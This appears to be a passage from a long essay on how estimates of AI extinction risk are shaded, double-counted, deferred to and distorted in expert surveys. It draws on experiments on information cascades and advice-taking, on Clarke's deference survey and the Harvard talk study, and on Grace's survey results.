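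Cascades do occur, but later work suggests that people copy each other less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. When the evidence favoured following others, most participants stuck with their own signal. On average, they abandoned it only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

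Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that Weizsäcker's conclusion was too harsh because he had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had already fixed it. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When people should have trusted their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. In the new analysis, participants needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before following others. Both analyses found that people lean towards their own evidence.

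This stubbornness helps the group. If the second researcher in the worked example always announced their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to 16%. If the first researcher hid 30% of worrying signals, it would fall from 39% to 23%. The original model's figures are therefore probably too high for researchers who have studied the arguments and formed a view. They may be more realistic for people who have no evidence of their own.

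Stubbornness does not prevent double counting. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested double counting directly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers produced independent estimates of equal quality, so the best answer was close to their average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

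In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw computer A's estimate of 12, followed by the average of 12 and each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how these numbers were produced and had five minutes, so they could have worked out the original estimates. Anyone who averaged the four numbers they saw would have counted computer A's estimate several times and answered 9.88. Enke and Zimmermann reported in a 2013 version of the paper that the median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

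Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). In the main version, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 among those who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the others. Tripling the payment for a correct answer made no difference, but the median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. Participants seem to have missed the need for a correction when they had a lot of information to handle.

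AI researchers are probably better at statistics than the average participant in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, and participants who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability showed less correlation neglect. But Enke and Zimmermann told participants exactly which reports overlapped, which nobody does for p(doom). They also found correlation neglect when participants predicted German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts shared information, which is closer to how people learn about AI risk.

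None of these experiments gave participants a political reason to shade. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, came closest with a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others, and observed substantial cascades. But paying students to agree about an urn creates very different pressures from those on someone briefing a minister about extinction.

### Saying whose estimate it is

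Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people interested in AI safety were double counting on a large scale. Many of them gave a date for the arrival of powerful AI, but few seemed to have worked one out themselves. Clarke worried that people were treating each other's dates as independent when all of them might trace back to the same ten or so people. He had not established this, and he launched a survey to learn whom people deferred to. He thought that discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem.

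Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter on the post, had seen something similar in 2018. More than a dozen people said that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and they believed it because smart people they trusted said so. Gaensbauer talked to a couple of those smart people and traced the claim through others to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A shared source can be excellent, but the people who repeated his claim added no evidence for it, and they would have repeated a mistake just as readily.

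Clarke's remedy is for people to say how they got their number and to ask others how they reached their views. Someone might explain that they defer to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, because she seems to have thought about it most. Someone else might admit they spent half an hour putting their own guesses into her model.

For p(doom), following this advice would largely prevent double counting. A listener who learns that three colleagues all got their figure from one person can count it once, and move from 5% to 14% instead of 59%. This can't correct a number that the original source shaded, but it prevents the error from growing from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 14. The listener also learns whose motives to examine. Hinton came close to following the advice when he gave METR both his independent impression and his all-things-considered estimate. A listener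 who already knows the opinions he took into account should learn mainly from his independent impression.

The remedy depends on people knowing where their views came from, which is hard. Another commenter, Emrik, pointed out that someone may believe they are responding to technical arguments when they are deferring to whoever presented them. Other people have usually also selected which arguments get passed on. A speaker can repeat only the frightening arguments to raise alarm, or only the comforting ones to calm people. The listener would then form a distorted p(doom) that feels like an independent impression, even though nobody stated a false number. Some people may also prefer not to say whom they defer to. Gaensbauer had spent a year asking people this and rarely got an answer.

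### When learning and social pressure combine

The cascade model leaves out reputation, and Kuran's account of preference falsification is mostly about people who already know what they believe. Kuran and Sunstein combined the two in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They started from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge a danger to be more likely when examples come to mind easily. Talk about a risk therefore makes the risk seem more likely, which leads to more talk. Others go along, whatever they believe, to avoid looking ignorant or callous.

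One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical waste dump. Alarm about the dump in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped bring about a costly federal clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the fear was far greater than the evidence of harm to residents' health justified, and that doubters had reason to keep quiet. They called people who deliberately set off such cascades *availability entrepreneurs*, and recognised that some do so for good causes.

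Their best-known cases are of excessive alarm, but the same combination could spread undue calm. Suppose a respected researcher believes 30% but says 10% to sound sensible. Several colleagues with little evidence of their own treat the stated figure as evidence and come to believe it. A worried colleague, now surrounded by people who sincerely think 30% is too high, also says 10%. If the first researcher had instead believed 10% and said 30% to raise alarm, a sceptical colleague would have ended up hiding their view.

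The two parts of such a cascade respond differently to news. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a pure information cascade is fragile, since it rests on little more evidence than one person has. A single new public fact can overturn it, and so can a mere suspicion that the facts have changed. In one of their examples, the right answer has a 5% chance of having changed after 100 people have chosen, but the group has a more than 9% chance of reversing its choice. A community that reconsiders AI risk after every new model could therefore swing between calm and alarm more often than the evidence warrants. Conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent is usually sturdier, because evidence that changes someone's mind doesn't make it safer to say so.

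Learning also makes past shading harder to detect. Suppose one researcher in ten believes 30% but says 10%, and the other nine, who would otherwise have reached 30%, sincerely adopt the lower number. In an anonymous survey, nine would report 10% and one would report 30%, for an average of 12%. That is only 2 percentage points above the public average of 10%, even though shading lowered the group's average credence by 18 points.

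## How far a newcomer who defers is misled

A student who has just heard of AI risk can't yet weigh the technical arguments, but can see that Geoffrey Hinton puts p(doom) at 10–20%. A student who moves towards that figure because Hinton gave it is *deferring* to him. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, called this reasonable for people who don't know much about AI, since the opinion of someone who has spent years on the subject is evidence. But he worried about new members of the community, who may defer most to famous people and know least about how much the experts disagree.

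A newcomer can read a number in a second, while the arguments behind it may fill a book. Newcomers also seldom know enough about the speaker to suspect that the number is shaded.

### Whom people say they defer to

In October 2022, Clarke launched a survey asking users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to rank the three people they deferred to most about when powerful AI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the 91 responses. Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, named about twice as often as anyone further down the list.

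Even these few sources were not independent. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. He also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones.

The many respondents who named themselves may have overstated their independence. Clarke thought people with their own views had more reason to answer, because it is "cool" to have them. A commenter, jtm, added that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they lack their own view, so the results show only whom people claim to defer to. Someone who spent half an hour checking Cotra's assumptions could honestly have named either Cotra or themselves.

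Anyone could take the survey, and it didn't measure how much weight respondents gave to each person. It was also about dates, and nobody appears to have run a similar one about p(doom). The survey is four years old, and newcomers today might well name Hinton, who had not begun his public warnings in 2022.

### From the expert's number to the newcomer's

Suppose a newcomer starts with an estimate s and gives a weight w to experts whose average stated estimate is m. The newcomer ends up at:

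(1 − w)s + wm

If a newcomer starts at 5% and gives 70% weight to experts who believe 30% but say 20%, the newcomer's new estimate is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.5%. It would have been 22.5% if the experts had been honest. The error is 7 percentage points, which is the weight (0.7) times the average shading (10 points). If the same experts had said 40%, the newcomer would have ended up 7 points too high, at 29.5%.

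The average matters because a newcomer usually hears from several people. If one expert in five shades by 10 points and the newcomer weights them all equally, the average shading is 2 points and the error is 1.4 points. If the newcomer gives half the weight to the one who shades, the error rises to 3.5 points. When newcomers concentrate on a few famous people, as Clarke's respondents did, each of those people can mislead them more by shading.

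### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have measured w in many experiments, though not for p(doom). In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give others' opinions less weight than their own. They attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used a typical procedure. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's guess for each and could revise their own. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. The weight of advice is:

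(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. If the student gave the advice a weight of 0.27, the average in the experiment, the answer would change to about 1885. Students who knew more gave advice less weight, which suggests that newcomers to a subject give it more.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.39, rising to 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested high-quality advice. For subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices, it was 0.55 when participants had no particular reason to think the adviser good or bad. The table applies these weights to a newcomer who starts with a p(doom) of 5% and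 listens to experts who believe 30%.

| Weight on experts | Where the weight comes from | Experts say 20% | Experts say 30% (honest) | Experts say 40% | Error from shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Yaniv, historical dates | 9.1% | 11.8% | 14.5% | 2.7 points |
| 0.39 | Bailey and colleagues, all studies | 10.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% | 3.9 points |
| 0.48 | Bailey and colleagues, advice that seemed good | 12.2% | 17.0% | 21.8% | 4.8 points |
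| 0.55 | Bailey and colleagues, uncertain questions | 13.3% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 5.5 points |
| 0.70 | Invented example | 15.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 7.0 points |

A newcomer who gives experts little weight is misled only slightly by shading, but also learns little from them. At a weight of 0.27, the newcomer ends up with a p(doom) of about 12% even if every expert honestly says 30%.

Real newcomers could easily give experts more weight than people do in these experiments. Participants wrote their own guess first, while somebody who hears Hinton's number before forming any view has nothing to average it with, so the weight w may be close to 1. The advisers were also often other students, and in 111 of the 129 samples participants dealt with them only through a computer.

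There are also reasons to expect newcomers to give advice less weight than participants in these experiments did. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) points out that most of the experiments don't study advice in the ordinary sense, an opinion offered to help somebody decide. The advisers also typically had no cause to promote. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, suggests that discounting advice is a sensible habit because trusting too much can end badly. The habit seems hard to break. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants still favoured their own judgment after the experimenters told them how they compared with the adviser.

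Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion, which the simple model ignores. Suppose a newcomer at 5% gives a weight of 0.5 to an expert who says 20% but only 0.1 to one who says 60%. The first expert moves the newcomer to 12.5% and the second only to 10.5%. An expert who believes 60% could therefore bring the newcomer slightly closer to that belief by saying 20%. A campaigner who believes 20% but says 60% would leave the newcomer less worried than an honest answer would.

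### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a science book talk at Harvard. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People gave their p(doom) anonymously before and after, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

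Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose two answers they could match. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but respondents were choosing between seven ranges, and 61% chose the same range both times. Those who had known least about the subject changed their answers most.

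| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people with little prior familiarity also gained the most confidence in their answers. Familiarity was barely related to people's starting estimates, so these newcomers probably began near 50%. If they took Soares's estimate to be 95%, a 12-point rise implies that they gave it a weight of 12/45, or about 0.27, the same as among Yaniv's students.

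That match is probably a coincidence, because the newcomers heard an hour of discussion and may have found the arguments convincing. No comparison group heard only Soares's number, or heard the arguments from somebody unknown, so the study can't separate persuasion from deference. Only 15 participants had little familiarity with the subject, and all of them had chosen to attend a talk on the end of humanity. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

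In a reply to Clarke's 2022 post, aaron_mai proposed a more direct test. An organiser would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. The organiser would vary whether the other person was an expert in the field, an expert in something else or a layperson. Randomly varying the number shown as well would reveal how much of the shading in an estimate carries over into the estimates of people who see it.

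The same commenter suggested comparing people's answers with a rule that multiplies their own odds by the other person's. This rule gives strange results for p(doom). A newcomer at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) who heard an expert say 20% (1 to 4) would drop to 1.3% (1 to 76). Any number below 50% lowers the newcomer's estimate, although an expert who says 20% usually means it as a warning.

### When a sincere number misleads

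Newcomers can also be wrong about how an expert arrived at a number. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) points out that most probabilities people hear from experts, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from well-understood procedures. When an AI researcher says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, outsiders assume a similar procedure, but the researcher may mean only that it seems "unlikely but far from impossible".

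Valentine compares someone who states a guessed p(doom) to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would feel cheated even if the guess was sincere.

Evan Hubinger's p(doom) of over 10% caused this kind of confusion in September 2026. Gold (2026) complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people would take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk thought the number sounded scientific, as if Hubinger knew something the rest of us don't. Hubinger had presented it as his own opinion, though, writing "I personally think" in the same sentence.

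In the simple model, mistaking a gut feeling for a calculation raises w. Suppose a newcomer at 5% would give a weight of 0.3 to an expert's gut feeling and 0.8 to a calculation. If the expert's gut feeling is an honest 20%, the newcomer should move to 9.5%, but will move to 17% if they mistake it for a calculation. This error of 7.5 points is slightly larger than the one from shading in the original example. The same mistake can also make people too calm. Someone who starts at 50%, like the average member of the Harvard audience, would be far too reassured by a gut feeling of 10% that they took for a calculation.

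Gold wants AI company employees to warn people without giving numbers. That would prevent the confusion, but listeners would have to guess how large a risk the speaker had in mind. Valentine considers several alternatives, including vague words and quoting a survey, and finds a drawback in each. The most informative alternative is to say that no good models exist, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced to choose. But Valentine admits that people who quote the number tend to leave out the explanation.

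### Correcting for suspected shading

A newcomer who has read about shading may try to undo it. In the table, the experts say 20%, and the newcomer again starts at 5% and gives the experts a weight of 0.7. Each error is the distance between where the newcomer ends up and where they would have ended up if the experts had stated their real credence.

| What the newcomer does with the 20% | Ends at | Error if experts believe 30% | Error if experts believe 20% | Error if experts believe 10% |
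|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 15.5% | 7 too low | None | 7 too high |
| Adds 10 points | 22.5% | None | 7 too high | 14 too high |
| Subtracts 10 points | 8.5% | 14 too low | 7 too low | None |
| Ignores it | 5% | 17.5 too low | 10.5 too low | 3.5 too low |

A newcomer who corrects for shading in the wrong direction doubles the error, and even a correction in the right direction is a mistake if the estimate was never shaded. A newcomer with some evidence about the direction should therefore make only a partial correction. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the experts shaded down by 10 points, and a 30% chance that they shaded up by 10, should add 4 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10).

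Ignoring the experts is the worst choice in two of the three cases. Neither their numbers nor the newcomer's own 5% has data behind it, so rejecting theirs for lack of data may feel more rigorous than it is. Still, somebody who discovers a single exaggeration could stop listening, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Some people go further and move away from a source they distrust. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". If the AI critic Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, people who don't take him seriously might become more convinced that it is coming soon. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate to sell products might hear "10%" and become less worried. The experiments on advice mostly wouldn't show this, because researchers usually record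 a move away from advice as a weight of zero.

Different groups may also give the same warnings different weight. According to *YouGov's Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is a reason not to assume that the whole public weighs warnings the same way, though it doesn't show that conservatives heard experts' numbers and rejected them.

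### Choosing whom to believe

Honest experts disagree so much that the choice of expert can matter far more than shading. With the same starting point and weight, a newcomer would end up at about 71% after deferring only to someone who says 99%, and at about 1.5% after deferring only to Yann LeCun, who considers an asteroid strike more likely than doom from AI.

Garfinkel recommended looking at a source's past forecasts. By the time he wrote, Yudkowsky was publicly saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about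 AI risk for a long time.

The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Garfinkel himself called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. Someone who raises a new danger early also has more chances to be visibly wrong than a cautious colleague who never makes a forecast.

A poor forecasting record doesn't show that someone is shading. Yudkowsky seems to have believed his nanotechnology forecast, since by Garfinkel's account it was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. But if someone's dramatic forecasts tend to be too high, or their reassurances keep turning out wrong, a newcomer can give the next one less weight without knowing what caused the errors.

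The views of a group of experts also depend on who chooses to join it. Another commenter on Clarke's post, Emrik, noted that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents in a large survey of philosophers. People who doubt that God exists may be less likely to specialise in the subject. Similarly, people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who think it is safe may be more comfortable building it. A newcomer who asks only one of these groups could get a skewed answer even if everybody is honest.

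### How to read an estimate

Before looking up anybody's p(doom), write down your own, even if it is a wild guess. Otherwise you won't be able to tell later how much of your view came from someone else. Then ask four questions about each number you find:

1. **What event does it describe?** Check whether it covers only extinction.
2. **What is the deadline?** Look for it in the original statement, and check for conditions too, such as companies carrying on unimpeded.
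3. **Is it an independent impression?** Ask for one if you plan to combine several people's estimates. If you are going to rely on one person, the all-things-considered estimate is usually more useful.
4. **Where did it come from?** It could be a calculation, a gut feeling or a figure borrowed from somebody else. Count a shared source only once.

Hubinger answers the first two questions well by specifying the death of all humans within ten years. His phrase "I personally think" suggests an independent impression, but he may already have allowed for his colleagues' views, and he gave the figure without a calculation. A newcomer should therefore treat it as one well-informed person's judgment.

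## What shading does to surveys and averages of expert estimates

A newcomer who doesn't want to rely on one famous person can look up the average of many experts' estimates. If some experts shade up and others shade down, the errors may largely cancel. But the average could still mislead in four ways. Respondents may mostly shade in one direction, even when they answer anonymously. They may honestly repeat public numbers that somebody else shaded. People with certain views may be more willing to answer. And whoever reports the results can pick the statistic that suits them.

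### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people answered. The main questions were about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The team promised to anonymise the results, but they emailed people individually and paid them $50 each, so respondents had to trust that promise. Respondents to the previous round read in the questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, would control their data.

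Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed people without collecting personal information. It asked how far they agreed with nine statements, but didn't ask for their p(doom). Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The people who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned. This may be because they hadn't read the arguments, or they may have been unconcerned already and so had little reason to read them.

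O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. The team presented this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but the question was about priorities, and a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% could still worry most about jobs. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the two surveys may well describe the same sort of researcher.

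AI safety leaders give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. None went below 5%, the median answer to most of the questions that Grace's team asked. One critic complained that the organisers had favoured guests who shared a particular outlook, adding to the field's usual self-selection.

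*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel as 339 carefully chosen experts from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's figure for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

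| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 AI experts | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Their single biggest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
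| Summit survey | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel of AI experts | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

Other recent results sound more alarming but are even harder to compare. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study covered dangers as different as fraud and AI systems pursuing unintended goals, so "catastrophic" presumably meant something much milder than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured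 slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Concern may have grown since then, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

### Small changes in wording

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. One asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and another asked the same about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general.

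In odds, that is a factor of 2.1, nearly as large as the shading in the example of a researcher who believes 30% and says 15%. But the two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. In the loss-of-control group, 51% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 47% in the other group. Because people favour round numbers, a small shift in that share from below half to above half was enough to double the median. With 661 people in one group and 1,321 in the other, a gap of 4 percentage points could be due to chance.

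Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. Some respondents named the year by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed years, and their combined forecast was 34 years away.

The most extreme case comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates. Some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". They gave estimates of the risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought experts were less susceptible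 because most of them already had views.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace addresses the worry that researchers who answer 5% really mean something tiny. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1 rather than 5. I find this a convincing defence of the median, but it leaves open whether a person who says 5% would say 2% or 12% if the question were worded differently.

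### Shaded answers and borrowed ones

A respondent who wants to influence the result has little reason to shade in a large survey. If one of the 1,321 people who answered the general question had said 60% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by only 0.04 percentage points. Among the 59 people in the summit survey, the same change would have raised the mean by 0.8 points, and shading from 60% down to 10% would have lowered it by as much. Small surveys of people who care deeply about the outcome are therefore more exposed to deliberate shading in both directions.

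Habit could matter more in a large survey. Someone who has told colleagues 10% for years, to sound sensible, may type 10% into an anonymous form without thinking about it. A campaigner used to saying 50% may do the same.

Respondents can also pass on somebody else's shading. A researcher who has never considered the question may well start from a published estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, according to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute. The background documents mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of 10% and a similar one by Joseph Carlsmith. One participant suspected that many others took these to be the highest estimates a sensible person could give, and didn't want to exceed them.

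There is no sign that Ord or Carlsmith shaded their figures. But if they had, the distortion would have affected the results through participants who honestly treated 10% as a ceiling. Most participants ended up far below 10% anyway. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

Some respondents may also borrow their numbers from earlier AI Impacts surveys. Newspapers widely reported the surveys' median of 5%, and a respondent with no opinion might repeat it in the next round. This could help explain why the median has hardly moved since 2016, but not why it was already 5% that year, before newspapers had reported it.

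### Who answers and who doesn't

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about existential risk.

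Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey can lose a sceptic. If many sceptics refused, the remaining answers would be too high on average, even if all were honest. Grace replies that few people had the chance to do this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

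Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that busy senior people would be missing from the results. The survey team's checks support her guess. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. However, seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

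Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They were unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, yet their median estimate was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", which limits how many could have been committed campaigners.

This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the 5% median, but a milder bias among everyone else could have been enough to produce it. On a related question, which almost all respondents answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as other people (58/42), only half of all the researchers on the list would share it. Any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. The opposite bias is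 just as possible. Since 38% gave at least 10%, the true median would be 10% or more if everyone else was at least 1.6 times as likely to respond as they were (62/38).

Differences of that size are plausible, given how unevenly industry and academia responded, but nobody has shown that willingness to respond depended on p(doom) to that extent. Grace accepts that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate. In 2024 her team asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research. One wanted to stop it from helping the case for slowing AI down, or from drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. A motive like that would keep sceptics out of the sample.

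O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the 2023 survey for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Grace in turn criticised their response rate, which she put at 4% and they reported as 7.6%. Both figures are correct. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey and 4.3% ended up in the final dataset of 4,260. Grace's own response rate was 15%, so most of the people her team contacted didn't answer either.

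### Choosing what to report

The mean probability that Grace's respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times. A journalist could accurately quote the mean to show that concern was easing, or the median to show that it was persistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results give headline writers even more figures to choose from. They could truthfully report that experts see a 62% chance of a major harm event caused by AI by 2050, but 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was enough to count as one. They could also report the 2% chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2100 and leave out that this estimate assumed slow progress.

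Some reporting errors are accidental. The abstract by Grace and colleagues correctly counts people who gave "at least" a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, but a later passage describes most of the same figures as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right for the question about losing control, where the median answer was 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. Field then repeated the stronger version. The difference matters when many people answer exactly 10%.

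### Ten estimates and three averages

Suppose ten researchers privately put p(doom) at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90%. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 22.3% and the median is 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which is 13.2% here. To calculate it, they convert each probability to odds, multiply the ten odds, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability.

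Now suppose some of the ten shade their answers. The table shows five ways this could happen.

| What people do | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 22.3% | 10% | 13.2% |
| Everyone above 15% halves their number | 12.8% | 10% | 8.3% |
| The two people at 10% say 5% | 21.3% | 5% | 11.6% |
| The two people at 10% say 20% | 24.3% | 20% | 15.2% |
| The person at 1% says 0.001% | 22.2% | 10% | 7.1% |
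| The person at 90% says 99.99% | 23.3% | 10% | 23.5% |

When the four most worried people halve their numbers, the mean falls by almost ten points and the median doesn't move. But the median can halve or double if just the two people in the middle change their answers, and the mean would hardly change. A single extreme answer at either end can distort the geometric mean of odds. For example, one optimist could bring it to zero by answering 0%.

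That weakness could matter in a real survey. Grace suspects that many of the researchers who answered 0% or 1% should have given tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that the difference doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. It could greatly affect a geometric mean.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers before taking the mean would protect the result from one extreme respondent, but not from shading by several people. In the example, this trimmed mean is 16.5% when everybody is honest and 10.3% when the four most worried people halve their numbers. No averaging method is safe from every pattern of shading, and an organiser would need to know who was shading and how in order to choose the best method.

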